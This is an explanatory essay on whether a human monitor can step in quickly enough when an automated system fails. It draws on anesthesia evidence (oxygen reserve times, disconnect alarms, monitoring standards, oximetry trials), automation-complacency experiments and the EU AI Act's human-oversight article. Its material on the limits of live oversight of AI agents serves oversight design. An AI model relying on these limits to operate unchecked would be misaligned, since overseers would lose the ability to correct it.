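# Can a Human Monitor Rescue an Autonomous System in a Crisis? The Evidence from Anesthesia

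## What rescue requires, and why anesthesia is a test case

General anesthesia is drug-induced unconsciousness that lets surgeons operate on a patient who feels nothing and does not move. The same drugs weaken or stop breathing and disturb the circulation. During the operation, the patient therefore depends on machines and on an anesthesia professional (an anesthesiologist, trainee or nurse anesthetist), who gives the anesthetic and watches the patient throughout. The machines usually work, but when something fails, the anesthesia professional has to rescue the patient, which means noticing the failure, working out its cause and correcting it before it does lasting harm.

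Many safety plans for automated systems, including AI agents, rely on a person in much the same position. AI agents are AI systems that use tools to carry out many steps toward a goal without a person directing each one. Whether the person monitoring a system can step in soon enough is partly an empirical question, and anesthesia has an unusual amount of evidence on it, including measured reaction times, alarm counts, filmed simulator crises and decades of injury records.

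### A routine operation

When a healthy adult has a gallbladder removed, the anesthesia professional injects one drug to cause unconsciousness and usually another to paralyze the muscles, then passes a breathing tube into the windpipe and connects it to the anesthesia machine through a loop of hoses called the breathing circuit. From then on, the ventilator pushes a set volume of gas into the lungs a set number of times a minute, and infusion pumps deliver drugs at set rates. The professional chooses these settings and the oxygen concentration, and changes them as the surgery and the patient's condition require. *The Cognitive Transaction* (Warner, Stucky and colleagues, 2026) describes a single case as managing a ventilator, pumps, monitors and an electronic record at the same time, each with its own stream of data to interpret.

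Four measurements do most of the work of showing how the patient is.

- **Oxygen saturation** is the share of the blood's hemoglobin that carries oxygen. A pulse oximeter, usually a clip on the finger, estimates it continuously, and in a healthy patient on extra oxygen it sits near 100%.
- **Exhaled carbon dioxide** appears as a wave on a screen, one wave per breath. If no breath comes back from the lungs, the wave should vanish.
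- **Blood pressure** usually comes from an inflating cuff on the arm.
- **Heart rhythm** comes from the electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity.

The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) sets minimum standards for this monitoring, which the teaching site OpenAnesthesia summarizes in *ASA Standards for Basic Anesthetic Monitoring*. A qualified professional must stay in the room throughout. During general anesthesia, the oximeter, carbon dioxide monitor and electrocardiogram must run continuously, and if the patient is on a ventilator, an alarm must sound when the breathing circuit disconnects. Blood pressure only has to be measured every five minutes. If it collapses just after a cuff reading, the next reading could be several minutes away, although other signs, such as a weakening pulse, may reveal the drop sooner.

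Anesthesia professionals watch the patient as well as the screens. *Nurse anesthetists' experiences using smart glasses to monitor patients' vital signs* lists skin color and facial expression among the things a nurse anesthetist watches. Earlier research cited in *Anesthesia personnel's visual attention regarding patient monitoring* found that staff spend about 5% of their time looking at the monitor during real cases. They must therefore notice much of what happens by hearing the oximeter's tone and the alarms, or by observing the patient directly.

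### Notice, diagnose, act

At an ASA panel in 1992, the Stanford anesthesiologist David Gaba argued that vigilance, the sustained readiness to notice a rare signal, is necessary but not sufficient. According to Edsall's *"Vigilance" Discussed by ASA Panel* (1993), Gaba said that an alert anesthetist can still address the wrong problem, or detect the right one and lose time deciding what to do about it.

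Injury records fit this. OpenAnesthesia describes a study of brain injury and death in anesthesia care that sorted errors in clinicians' awareness of the situation into failures to perceive information, to understand its implications and to plan for complications. Failures of perception were the most common kind, at 42%, and the other 58% were failures of understanding or planning.

A rescue succeeds, then, only if all three steps fit into the time available:

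**T(notice) + T(diagnose) + T(act) < rescue window**

T(notice) is the time from the first detectable sign of the failure until the person recognizes that something is wrong. T(diagnose) is the time the person then takes to find the cause, or enough of it to choose a remedy. T(act) is the time from that choice until the remedy takes effect. The rescue window is the time between the first detectable sign and lasting harm. Rescue succeeds only if the three times add up to less than this window, so a fast reaction can make up for a slow diagnosis, but a long enough delay at any one step makes the rescue fail.

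In practice the steps overlap. A good first action can also serve as a test, and it can keep the patient safe while the search for the cause continues.

### A disconnected breathing circuit

Suppose the breathing tube disconnects from the circuit halfway through the operation. The ventilator keeps cycling, but the gas escapes into the room. A paralyzed patient cannot breathe unaided and has only the oxygen already in the lungs and blood.

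Anesthesiologists know quite well how long that oxygen lasts, because they have produced nearly this situation on purpose. In *Effects of positive end-expiratory pressure and oxygen concentration on non-hypoxemic apnea time* (2023), a trial at a Beijing hospital, doctors ventilated 60 adults by mask, placed the breathing tube, and left it disconnected until saturation fell to 90%. Among patients who had received 60% oxygen with no added pressure to hold the lungs open, the fall to 90% took an average of 192 seconds (standard deviation 70). Saturation took 144 of those seconds to fall from 100% to 96%, and only about 49 more to reach 90%.

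Of the oxygen concentrations in the trial, 60% is closest to ordinary practice. *Effects of lowering inspiratory oxygen fraction during microvascular decompression* reports that many anesthesiologists give high concentrations only at the start and end of an anesthetic. Morkane, McKenna and colleagues (2018), in *Intraoperative oxygenation in adult patients undergoing surgery (iOPS)*, found a median of 50% during major surgery in 29 British hospitals. The typical time may therefore be somewhat shorter than 192 seconds.

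A saturation of 90% is not yet lasting harm. The trial's doctors resumed ventilation at that point, so treating it as the end of the window builds in a safety margin. The margin is smaller than it looks because saturation falls by about 30% a minute once the store of oxygen has gone, according to OpenAnesthesia's *Preoxygenation*. Ventilation also takes time to work. In the Beijing trial, the readings kept falling after ventilation resumed, to lows between 80% and 89%, and took 40 to 45 seconds on average to return to 96%.

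The correct response to a low-pressure alarm is well rehearsed. *The Low-Pressure Alarm Condition* (Raphael, 1998) describes a monitor that sounds when pressure in the circuit has stayed below a set level for more than 15 seconds. The professional first scans the oximeter, the carbon dioxide reading and the pressure gauge, then checks the circuit. This check should take a few seconds and begins at the Y-piece, the connector nearest the patient, where disconnections most often occur. If nothing is visibly disconnected, the professional switches from the ventilator to squeezing a bag by hand. The switch eliminates the ventilator as a possible cause, and if the patient's chest rises, it also restores breathing. If the machine itself is at fault, the fallback is a separate self-inflating bag with its own oxygen cylinder.

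The table applies the condition to two cases, one with a working alarm and one without. The 15 seconds for the alarm and the 144 seconds for saturation to reach 96% are published figures. The other times are assumptions for illustration: 10 seconds to react, 15 to find the gap, and 10 to close it and deliver a breath.

| | Pressure alarm sounds | No alarm; the person reacts when saturation reaches 96% |
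|---|---|---|
| T(notice) | 15 + 10 = 25 s | 144 + 10 = 154 s |
| T(diagnose) | 15 s | 15 s |
| T(act) | 10 s | 10 s |
| Total | 50 s | 179 s |
| Left before 90% saturation | 142 s | 13 s |

The alarm leaves time for a wrong guess or two, whereas without it, fifteen seconds spent readjusting a finger clip that wasn't the problem would use up all the time left. The person responds equally fast in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from which signal arrives first.

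Pressure alarms sometimes fail to sound during a disconnection. Raphael suggests that the most common reason is a threshold set too low, and also mentions a pillow that partly blocked the open connector, which kept the pressure up. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's *The Elusive Disconnect Alarm Examined* proposes abandoning the term "disconnect alarm" because such alarms miss some disconnections and sound when there are none. A carbon dioxide monitor is a valuable backup because it shows a disconnection at once in a paralyzed patient, as Kodali notes in *The integrity of anesthetic apparatus*. But it can also mislead. *Prolonged Phantom Square Wave Capnograph Tracing* describes a false carbon dioxide wave and warns against letting any monitor replace observation of the patient. Newer ventilators combine carbon dioxide, pressure, volume and flow sensors, according to University of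 Detroit Mercy's *AGM*. This should make disconnections that trigger no alarm rarer than they were when Raphael wrote.

### Why average speed is not enough

The condition has to hold in each case separately. One professional might take 60 seconds over every disconnection, while another takes 20 seconds in 95 cases out of 100 and five minutes in the other five. The second is faster on average, at 34 seconds, but with a window of 192 seconds fails to rescue five patients in 100, while the first rescues them all. The rate of failed rescues depends on the probability that the total time exceeds the window, which is hard to infer from a mean reaction time.

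The window varies as well. If times in the Beijing trial followed a bell curve, about one patient in six would reach 90% in under 122 seconds (a rough estimate, since each group had only 15 patients). And these were fairly healthy adults. Other circumstances move the figure a great deal:

- In *Comparison of safe duration of apnea and intubation time* (2017), patients whom doctors had ventilated with ordinary air reached 90% in 64 seconds on average, against 470 seconds for those on pure oxygen.
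- OpenAnesthesia gives 2.7 minutes for morbidly obese patients and 6 minutes for non-obese ones.
- *Personalizing Peri-Intubation Oxygenation in Patients at Risk of Acute Hypoxemic Respiratory Failure*, a 2026 review, cites an average of 160 seconds for children and times as short as 97 seconds for newborns.

A short window and a slow rescue can also occur in the same patient. Many morbidly obese patients have sleep apnea, which can make a breathing tube harder to place. If the tube has slipped out of the windpipe, T(act) may be longest in the patient with the least oxygen in reserve.

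Malpractice claims provide some evidence about this tail. *Patient Injuries from Anesthesia Gas Delivery* summarizes a 1997 review of closed claims that covered 72 events involving gas delivery equipment, 76% of which ended in death or permanent brain damage. Misconnected and disconnected circuits were the most common causes of injury. These figures don't measure how often rescue fails, because a disconnection that someone corrects in thirty seconds harms nobody and produces no claim. Accidental disconnections are frequent, so presumably most are corrected before they cause harm.

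### Three jobs under one name

People often use the phrase "human oversight" without distinguishing three different jobs. A person may approve each action before the system takes it, watch the system live and step in when something goes wrong, or review its actions afterward. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) makes similar distinctions, sorting supervision by time into ex-ante, in-flight and ex-post, and separating a human in the loop, on the loop and after the loop.

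The time condition affects these jobs differently. Someone who must approve a command before an AI agent runs it can, in principle, take as long as needed, because the system waits. The danger is that approval becomes a formality, and Manheim and Homewood describe arrangements in which the person is there only to tick a box. Someone who reads the logs the next day has no deadline either, but may find harm that can't be undone. A bank can sometimes reverse a fraudulent transfer, but an anesthesia department that reviews a case after a brain injury can only make another such injury less likely.

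Only the live watcher has to act under time pressure. Manheim and Homewood hold that this kind of oversight is possible only where the person understands the system and can intervene before the harm occurs. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for anyone to supervise this way. They argue that a language model's changes to complex software don't meet the first requirement, because even the program's own developers often cannot tell what a change will do. Anesthesia is a fairly favorable setting for live rescue because it mostly meets both requirements. The watcher has years of training in what the signals mean and usually has minutes to intervene.

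### Operators and supervisors

The comparison is limited mainly because most anesthesia professionals run the system as well as watch it. Warner and colleagues write that they "operate within" their technology continuously. The person who has to notice the disconnection also placed the tube, chose the ventilator settings and has been adjusting the drugs all morning. Someone who only supervises, such as a person overseeing an agent on a long task, may have spent the past hour just watching a screen, and has to reconstruct what the system was doing before diagnosing the problem.

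Anesthesia professionals should generally be better rescuers than people who only watch, because they are more engaged and already know the state of the patient. Their success rates therefore can't be applied directly to people who only watch. Their failures probably transfer more readily, although operating also takes attention, and someone who is drawing up a drug may miss a change that an idle observer would have caught. The two roles also become more alike as machines take on more of the work, for instance where a computer measures the patient's response and adjusts the anesthetic dose.

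## The view that a trained person with good monitors does prevent disasters

Most patients come through general anesthesia unharmed. A common explanation is that a trained professional stays with them throughout, using monitors that reveal trouble early. A leading defender of this view is John Eichhorn, an anesthesiologist who chaired the committee behind Harvard's monitoring standards. In his lecture for the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF), *APSF 2023 Pierce Memorial Lecture Relates Anesthesia Monitoring and Technology* (2024), he credits such monitoring with virtually eliminating catastrophic accidents during anesthesia.

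The argument is that many disasters start with an easily fixed problem that nobody has noticed. Monitors shorten T(notice), which leaves the professional more time to find the cause and correct it. Eichhorn credits the people as well as the devices, and says that technology "cannot replace the human behavior it must elicit."

### The accidents behind the standards

Serious anesthetic accidents are too rare for one hospital to learn much from its own. In the 1970s Jeff Cooper, of Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, addressed this by studying critical incidents, which include near misses as well as injuries. His team interviewed 47 staff and trainee anesthesiologists at one teaching hospital for *Preventable anesthesia mishaps* (1978) and collected descriptions of 359 preventable incidents.

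Human error accounted for 82% of the incidents and overt equipment failure for 14%, although the team also blamed poor equipment design for many of the human errors. The most frequent incident was a disconnected breathing circuit, which a monitor can reveal and a person can often fix in seconds. Unintended changes in gas flow and swapped syringes were the next most frequent. These figures give only relative frequencies, because nobody knows what fraction of their incidents the anesthesiologists remembered or chose to mention.

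Malpractice costs then led to rules based on this kind of finding. According to Eichhorn, anesthesiologists made up 3% of Harvard's medical faculty but accounted for 12% of its insurer's payouts. Eichhorn's committee reviewed every anesthesia claim from 1976 to 1984 and concluded that most of the catastrophic accidents involved unrecognized breathing problems.

Harvard's nine teaching hospitals adopted mandatory standards on July 1, 1985, and the committee published them the next year in *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986). As summarized by Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues (1987), in *From the Literature*, they required:

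- an anesthetist in the room throughout
- blood pressure and heart rate readings at least every five minutes
- a continuous electrocardiogram
- continuous monitoring of breathing and of circulation, each by at least one listed method
- a disconnection monitor whenever a ventilator was in use
- an oxygen analyzer on every anesthesia machine, and a thermometer within reach

The standards listed pulse oximeters and carbon dioxide monitors only as optional methods, so they were mainly rules about what people had to do. Their early results therefore can't be credited simply to the two devices that defenders of monitoring now praise most.

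The rules spread quickly. The ASA approved its national standards in October 1986. *The Anesthesia Closed Claims Project* lists three later requirements: oximetry during all anesthetics (1990), a carbon dioxide check that the breathing tube is in the windpipe (1991), and oximetry in the recovery room (1992).

### What happened to the accident record

Islam and Auerbach's review of the evidence, *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, summarizes Eichhorn's comparison of accidents before and after the Harvard standards. Among more than a million anesthetics at the nine hospitals between 1976 and 1988, Eichhorn found 11 major accidents due solely to anesthesia. Eight were preventable failures to ventilate the patient or deliver enough oxygen, and only one of them happened after the standards took effect.

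The difference was not statistically significant. If the hospitals' caseload was steady, about 27% of the anesthetics came after mid-1985. Even if the standards had no effect and the eight accidents occurred at random, there was about a one-in-three chance that one or none would fall in that later period.

A longer record would be much more persuasive. Eichhorn says that the last Harvard accident of this kind occurred in August 1985, a month after the standards began. Seven preventable accidents occurred in the nine and a half years before the standards, or about three every four years. At that rate, the chance of ten years without one would be below one in a thousand. But Eichhorn's lecture gives no count of accidents or anesthetics for the years after 1988, and many other things also change over a longer period.

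Eichhorn's other main evidence is that Harvard anesthesiologists' malpractice premiums fell by 66% from 1986 to 1991. Eichhorn argues that this could only have followed a large drop in the number and severity of accidents. The fall is hard to dismiss, since insurers have reason to estimate risk accurately. But premiums also depend on legal costs, investment returns and insurers' expectations, so the size of the fall doesn't measure the size of the safety gain.

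National claims followed the same trend. According to APSF (2001), there were fewer claims for death, brain damage and respiratory mishaps in the 1990s than in earlier decades. Claims are a poor guide to injury rates, though, since not every injured patient sues.

Closed malpractice claims are useful for showing how injuries happen. *Adverse respiratory events in anesthesia* (1990) covers 1,541 of them, of which 522 involved breathing. Death or brain damage followed in 85% of those 522, and reviewers judged that better monitoring would have prevented 72% of the outcomes. Inadequate ventilation was the largest group, with 196 claims. In another 94, the breathing tube had gone into the esophagus, the passage to the stomach. Carbon dioxide monitoring is well suited to catching this error because the stomach does not give off carbon dioxide with every breath, as the lungs do.

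The 72% is a judgment by people who knew how each case ended. APSF's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* describes research in which, in individual cases, reviewers agreed poorly on whether a given monitor would have prevented the complication. They were also more likely to call care inappropriate when the injury was permanent. The 72% estimate supports the idea that unnoticed breathing problems caused many disasters, but it probably shouldn't be read as the share that monitors would have prevented.

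### How often a monitor gives the first sign

*The Australian incident monitoring study*, by Webb, Currie and colleagues, describes a larger collection of incident reports. Anesthetists from 90 hospitals and practices anonymously and voluntarily reported anything that reduced a patient's safety margin, or could have. A set of papers then analyzed the first 2,000 reports.

One of these, *Which monitor?* (1993), considered 1,256 incidents during general anesthesia. A monitor detected the problem first in 52% of them, and the oximeter and the carbon dioxide monitor together accounted for about half of those detections. In the other 48%, the first sign came some other way, such as from someone looking at the patient or the equipment. This result fits the view that monitors work best with a person beside them, because a person with only the screens or without any screens would have noticed many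 of the problems later.

Monitors also help detect equipment failures. Webb, Russell and colleagues found in *Equipment failure* that 177 of the 2,000 incidents were purely equipment failures, 97 of which could have threatened the patient's life. They judged that the monitors recommended in Australia and New Zealand would detect two-thirds of the 97. However, 42 of the 177 failures were in the monitors themselves, so the professional sometimes has to recognize that the monitor giving the warning is faulty.

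People were still the main source of trouble. In *Human Failure*, Williamson, Webb and colleagues report elements of human error in 83% of the incidents, almost the same share as Cooper's team found in Boston. Defenders of monitoring can accept this, since a person who sometimes causes a disconnection can still be good at correcting one. But the data can't show how often rescue succeeds, because unnoticed incidents go unreported and a voluntary system has no reliable count of the cases that went well.

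### Other reasons anesthesia became safer

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of monitoring from the effects of everything else that improved over the same years. Islam and Auerbach cite critics who think that better training, better medical knowledge and safer drugs did as much as the monitoring standards. Anesthesia machines also improved. These changes would reduce accidents even if nobody watched patients more closely.

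The timing gives the critics some support, because a good part of the improvement may have come before the rules often credited with it. Islam and Auerbach quote estimates of about 5,000 deaths a year from general anesthesia in the United States in the 1970s and about half that in the 1980s. The lower figure comes from a report published in 1985, before the ASA had any monitoring standards. Both estimates are rough, however, and some anesthesiologists were already using newer monitors by then.

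Harvard's experience is somewhat better evidence, because the standards began on a known date and were aimed at a specific kind of accident, which then became rarer. But it covers only a handful of accidents in one hospital system. Separating the effect of a monitor from everything else requires a trial that compares similar patients, treated in the same years, with and without the monitor.

### The pulse oximetry trial

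J. T. Moller and colleagues published such a trial in 1993, with 20,802 surgical patients in five Danish anesthesia departments. After the hospitals had put patients on the surgical lists, the researchers randomly assigned operating rooms to use pulse oximeters or go without, and they assigned emergency cases by drawing envelopes. They compared the two groups from each patient's arrival in the operating room until discharge from the recovery room.

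Most of the main results that follow come from *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring*, a review by Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues (2014). The reviewers define hypoxemia, or low oxygen in the blood, as a saturation below 90%.

| | With oximeter (10,312 patients) | Without oximeter (10,490 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff diagnosed hypoxemia | 7.9% | 0.4% |
| Received more than 3 liters of oxygen a minute in recovery | 6.5% | 2.8% |
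| Left the recovery room with an order for extra oxygen | 13.3% | 3.5% |
| Had one or more complications after surgery | 10% | 9.4% |
| Died in the hospital | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Deaths possibly related to anesthesia | 3 | 4 |

The top row measures how often the staff noticed hypoxemia, since they had no continuous oxygen reading in the second group. If hypoxemia was equally common in both groups, staff without an oximeter recognized only about one case in twenty. This is strong evidence that a trained person without the right instrument misses most episodes of low oxygen.

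Staff also acted on what they noticed, giving patients with oximeters more oxygen and more naloxone, a drug that reverses the effect of opioids on breathing. Fewer of these patients showed signs of poor blood supply to the heart during anesthesia (12, compared with 26 of those without oximeters). But their rates of complications and death were no better. The staff who assessed complications did not know which patients had oximeters, so the operating room team's hopes are unlikely to have affected that result.

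Pedersen and colleagues found five randomized trials with 22,992 participants in all, about nine-tenths of them from the Danish trial. Two small trials recorded every patient's oxygen saturation but hid the control group's readings from the staff caring for them. These trials showed that oximetry reduces hypoxemia as well as revealing it. In one, 7 of 15 control patients had falls in saturation that nobody recognized, compared with none of the patients whose readings staff could see. But the reviewers found no evidence that oximetry improved patients' outcomes, and they called its value for outcomes "questionable."

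In a questionnaire, however, 18% of the anesthesiologists in Moller's trial said that an oximeter had helped them avoid a serious event or complication, and 80% felt more secure using one. They may have been right about individual cases, but a clinician who responds to a low reading never learns whether the patient would otherwise have come to harm.

### How defenders of monitoring answer

Eichhorn replies that randomized trials can't settle the matter because the accidents are too rare. The seven preventable accidents before the Harvard standards amount to roughly one per 100,000 anesthetics, again assuming a steady caseload. At that rate, the 10,490 Danish patients without oximeters would have had an average of about 0.1 such accidents, so the trial would have been very unlikely to show a difference even if oximeters prevented every one.

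The trial was also too small to show whether oximetry prevents deaths. It had three deaths possibly related to anesthesia in one group and four in the other. If oximetry halved a death rate of four in 10,490, researchers would need roughly 120,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the reduction.

Pedersen and colleagues calculate that Moller's trial had an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overall complications from 9.5% to 8%. It didn't detect one, so oximetry probably doesn't produce a benefit of that size, at least in well-run hospitals. Most complications of surgery, such as infections, have little to do with whether someone noticed low oxygen, and many of the episodes that oximeters revealed were probably too mild or short to do lasting damage.

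Patients in the trial's comparison group had no oximeter, but a trained person still watched them. The trial therefore measured what one more monitor adds to that person's care, and its result does not suggest that patients would be as safe if the person left. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the trials took place in Denmark and the United States, where standards of care were high, and didn't reproduce situations with a high likelihood of disaster. A monitor might add more where staff are less experienced or have fewer other instruments.

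A later trial of 1,219 patients recovering from heart or chest surgery may show how an average can hide a real benefit. Transfers back to intensive care were similar with continuous oximetry (6.7%) and without it (8.5%), but transfers for lung problems were rarer with it (8 of 589 patients, against 27 of 630). Deaths did not differ. The lung finding deserves only modest weight, because it was one result among several and ward staff decided on transfers without fixed criteria.

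These replies are good reasons not to treat the trial as proof that monitoring fails. But the case for a large effect still depends on accident counts, premiums and claims, all of which have other possible explanations. There is strong evidence that monitors help people notice problems and act on them. Monitors plausibly prevent rare disasters this way, and probably do for disconnected circuits and misplaced tubes, where there are few steps between the signal and the remedy. It is much less certain that they do for problems that take longer to diagnose.

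### European law relies on the same view

The European Union's AI Act gives human overseers a role much like the anesthesia professional's. Its Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, a category that includes certain safety-related products and listed uses such as hiring and law enforcement. The first paragraph, reproduced in INNOQ's *Article 14*, requires designs that let people oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to:

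- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and detect anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar

*Article 14* thus covers noticing, diagnosing and acting, the same steps as a rescue in the operating room. Article 26 requires the organization that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. SAIG, a site that explains the act, adds that a formal appointment is not enough if the person can't interpret the output and intervene in time.

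The Harvard standards were more specific than Article 14. They specified who had to be in the room, how often to take readings and which failures needed a dedicated monitor. Article 14 sets no maximum time for noticing a fault or stopping the system, and being aware of automation bias is a weaker safeguard than an alarm that sounds when a circuit disconnects. Technical standards could add some of this detail, but they are behind schedule.

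Partly for that reason, the duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed it without changing the wording of Article 14. The duty will now start on December 2, 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. AI that controlled the dose in an anesthesia device would probably fall under the 2028 date. The European Commission may limit the requirement for such products where medical device law already gives equivalent protection.

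Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. If they are meant for public authorities, their providers and users have until August 2, 2030 to comply.

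## The view that reliable automation makes its supervisor less able to step in

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that as a machine takes over more of the work, the person who supervises it loses the practice and awareness needed to step in. Defenders of monitoring concentrate on giving a trained person better signals and mostly take that person's ability for granted. Bainbridge wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, but her reasoning applies to any job in which a person stands by in case a machine fails.

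### Bainbridge's argument

A designer who thinks people are unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator keeps the tasks that the designer couldn't work out how to automate, and must also watch the automation and take over if it fails.

Taking over requires physical skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, whereas a novice overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. After years of watching a machine do this, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. A takeover also requires more skill than normal running, because it usually means something is wrong with the plant.

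Knowledge fades in a similar way. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants then depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never have that experience.

The supervisor also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A supervisor who must suddenly take over has no time to do this. Researchers now describe such a supervisor as "out of the loop", meaning that they no longer follow the automation closely enough to take over.

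Bainbridge also held, citing earlier vigilance experiments, that even a motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the display, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. If engineers installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, checking its decisions is even harder, and the operator can judge only whether they seem acceptable.

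Finally, automation can hide a fault by compensating for it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 whose autopilot corrected for a failing engine. The pilot noticed nothing until the autopilot itself failed, and the plane fell thousands of feet before recovering. In an operating room, a pump that automatically raised the dose of a blood pressure drug could similarly hide steady bleeding.

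If Bainbridge is right, automation makes the supervisor slower to notice a problem, diagnose it and act on it, and less skillful when acting. By then, a machine that has been compensating for the fault may also have used up much of the safety margin.

Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and inexpensive. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. For slower failures, operators can gain time with responses they have practiced heavily on a simulator. They could also run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, though Bainbridge did not recommend a general return to manual control. The "final irony" is that the most successful automation may require the most training, because its operators rarely get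 to practice on the job.

Bainbridge described supervision as "only possible for someone who is in on-line control." Most anesthesia professionals still have that control, so they should be less likely than a plant supervisor to lose the ability to step in.

### Experiments on complacency

Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist at the Catholic University of America, tested part of this argument with a simple flight simulation. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an early version in which 24 adults tracked a target with a joystick and managed fuel by hand while a computer monitored four gauges. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. When the computer detected one, a red light came on and the computer corrected it. When the computer missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the shifted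 pointer and press a key.

The computer's reliability was constant for one group. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block for half of these participants and 9 of the 16 for the rest. For the other group, its reliability varied, alternating between the two rates. The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but in every later block the variable group caught more of the malfunctions the computer had missed. The variable group's detection rate rose above 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. When the researchers switched off the automation for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still caught fewer malfunctions than the variable group.

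Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 participants. After about 20 minutes, people whose computer's reliability stayed constant were much worse at detecting its failures than people whose computer's reliability varied. They attributed this to complacency, or unjustified confidence that all is well. But when watching the gauges was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently whether or not the computer's reliability varied.

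In the 1992 report, how well participants monitored the computer depended on whether its performance was steady, and only when other tasks competed for their attention. Participants whose computer caught 14 malfunctions in 16 did no worse than those whose computer caught 9, so the usual summary of this work, that people trust reliable machines too much, isn't quite accurate. An anesthesia professional drawing up drugs does have competing tasks. But the participants had a malfunction that the computer had missed to find at least every five minutes on average, so the experiments provide little evidence about a machine that fails once a year.

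The psychological cause is also uncertain. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (2018) predicted that people's minds would wander more when they supervised more reliable automation. In its experiment with 16 volunteers, mind wandering did not depend on reliability. An experiment this small could have missed a modest effect, but complacency may have more to do with where people choose to look than with daydreaming.

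### Experiments on taking over

Kaber and Endsley varied how much of a task the machine did. They had 30 students eliminate boxes moving toward the center of a screen, using ten levels of automation from fully manual to fully automatic. In some trials the automation stopped three times, for a minute each time, and the student had to work by hand.

The students dealt with the most boxes when they decided what to do and the computer did it. Kaber and Endsley reported improvements during both normal operation and failures, and recommended intermediate levels of automation that keep the person involved. Endsley had reached a similar conclusion in a 1995 study with Kiris.

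*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) summarizes the group's 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. With more automation, people performed better while it worked and worse when it failed. They also had less situation awareness, or knowledge of the system's current state. The group calls this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

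The average rank correlation with the degree of automation was 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after a breakdown, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Only nine experiments measured performance after a breakdown. The group found no intermediate level of automation that gave the benefits without the drawbacks. The drawbacks seemed to increase most when the machine went from analyzing the situation to choosing the action, although only a handful of experiments covered that change. In anesthesia, this would be the change from a monitor that estimates how deeply a patient is unconscious to a computer that sets the dose.

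### Whether the effect holds for professionals

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students doing simplified tasks. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) therefore tested licensed nuclear operating crews in a full-scale power plant simulator. The crews' situation awareness increased with more automation, and their performance during failures did not get measurably worse.

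Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The automation, which guided crews through procedures for checking the plant's pressure relief system, never failed. The "failure" was a valve that did not close, and working automation might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve. The awareness questions covered which readings were important, not their current values. Each condition had only eight crews, and the crews' own ratings suggested that they felt more out of the loop with more automation. Wickens and colleagues conclude that the question remains open for real workplaces.

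Their first objection is persuasive, but it also limits what the lumberjack effect can explain. Many emergencies in anesthesia, such as bleeding or an allergic reaction, start with the patient while the machines all work as intended. Equipment failure alone accounted for fewer than one in ten of the Australian incidents. When the problem starts with the patient, a ventilator that keeps running frees the professional for other tasks. The experiments on automation failure apply most directly to the smaller set of cases in which the machine fails or masks the problem.

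### The same doubt about people who check AI

Doctors have recently made similar arguments about AI in medicine. *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) warns against relying on clinicians' watchfulness to keep AI safe and suggests designs that would make their watchfulness more effective. Two articles from 2026 go further. All three are commentaries or analyses, and none reports a new experiment on how often clinicians catch AI errors.

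*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, BMJ, 2026) describes a specialist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst, which an AI tool flags as probable cancer. The specialist can accept the tool's answer, which could lead to an unnecessary biopsy, or reject it, which means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and risking liability if the tool was right. US and European regulators and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review AI output. The article calls it a "fragile assumption" that busy clinicians can do this reliably while also caring for patients.

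This is a different problem from Bainbridge's. The specialist did the examination, formed an independent opinion and has lost no skill. Extra work and personal risk discourage the specialist from overriding. More training would not change that, though different liability rules might.

In the Lancet viewpoint *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) also put much of the blame on institutions. They argue that AI can amplify existing inequities on a large scale, that a single supposedly neutral reviewer will miss harms to people who face several kinds of disadvantage at once, and that clinicians lack the time and freedom to question an algorithm's output. Only the last concerns the reviewer's ability to step in. Their remedies include giving communities the authority to suspend harmful systems and moving liability from clinicians to the organizations that design and deploy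 the systems.

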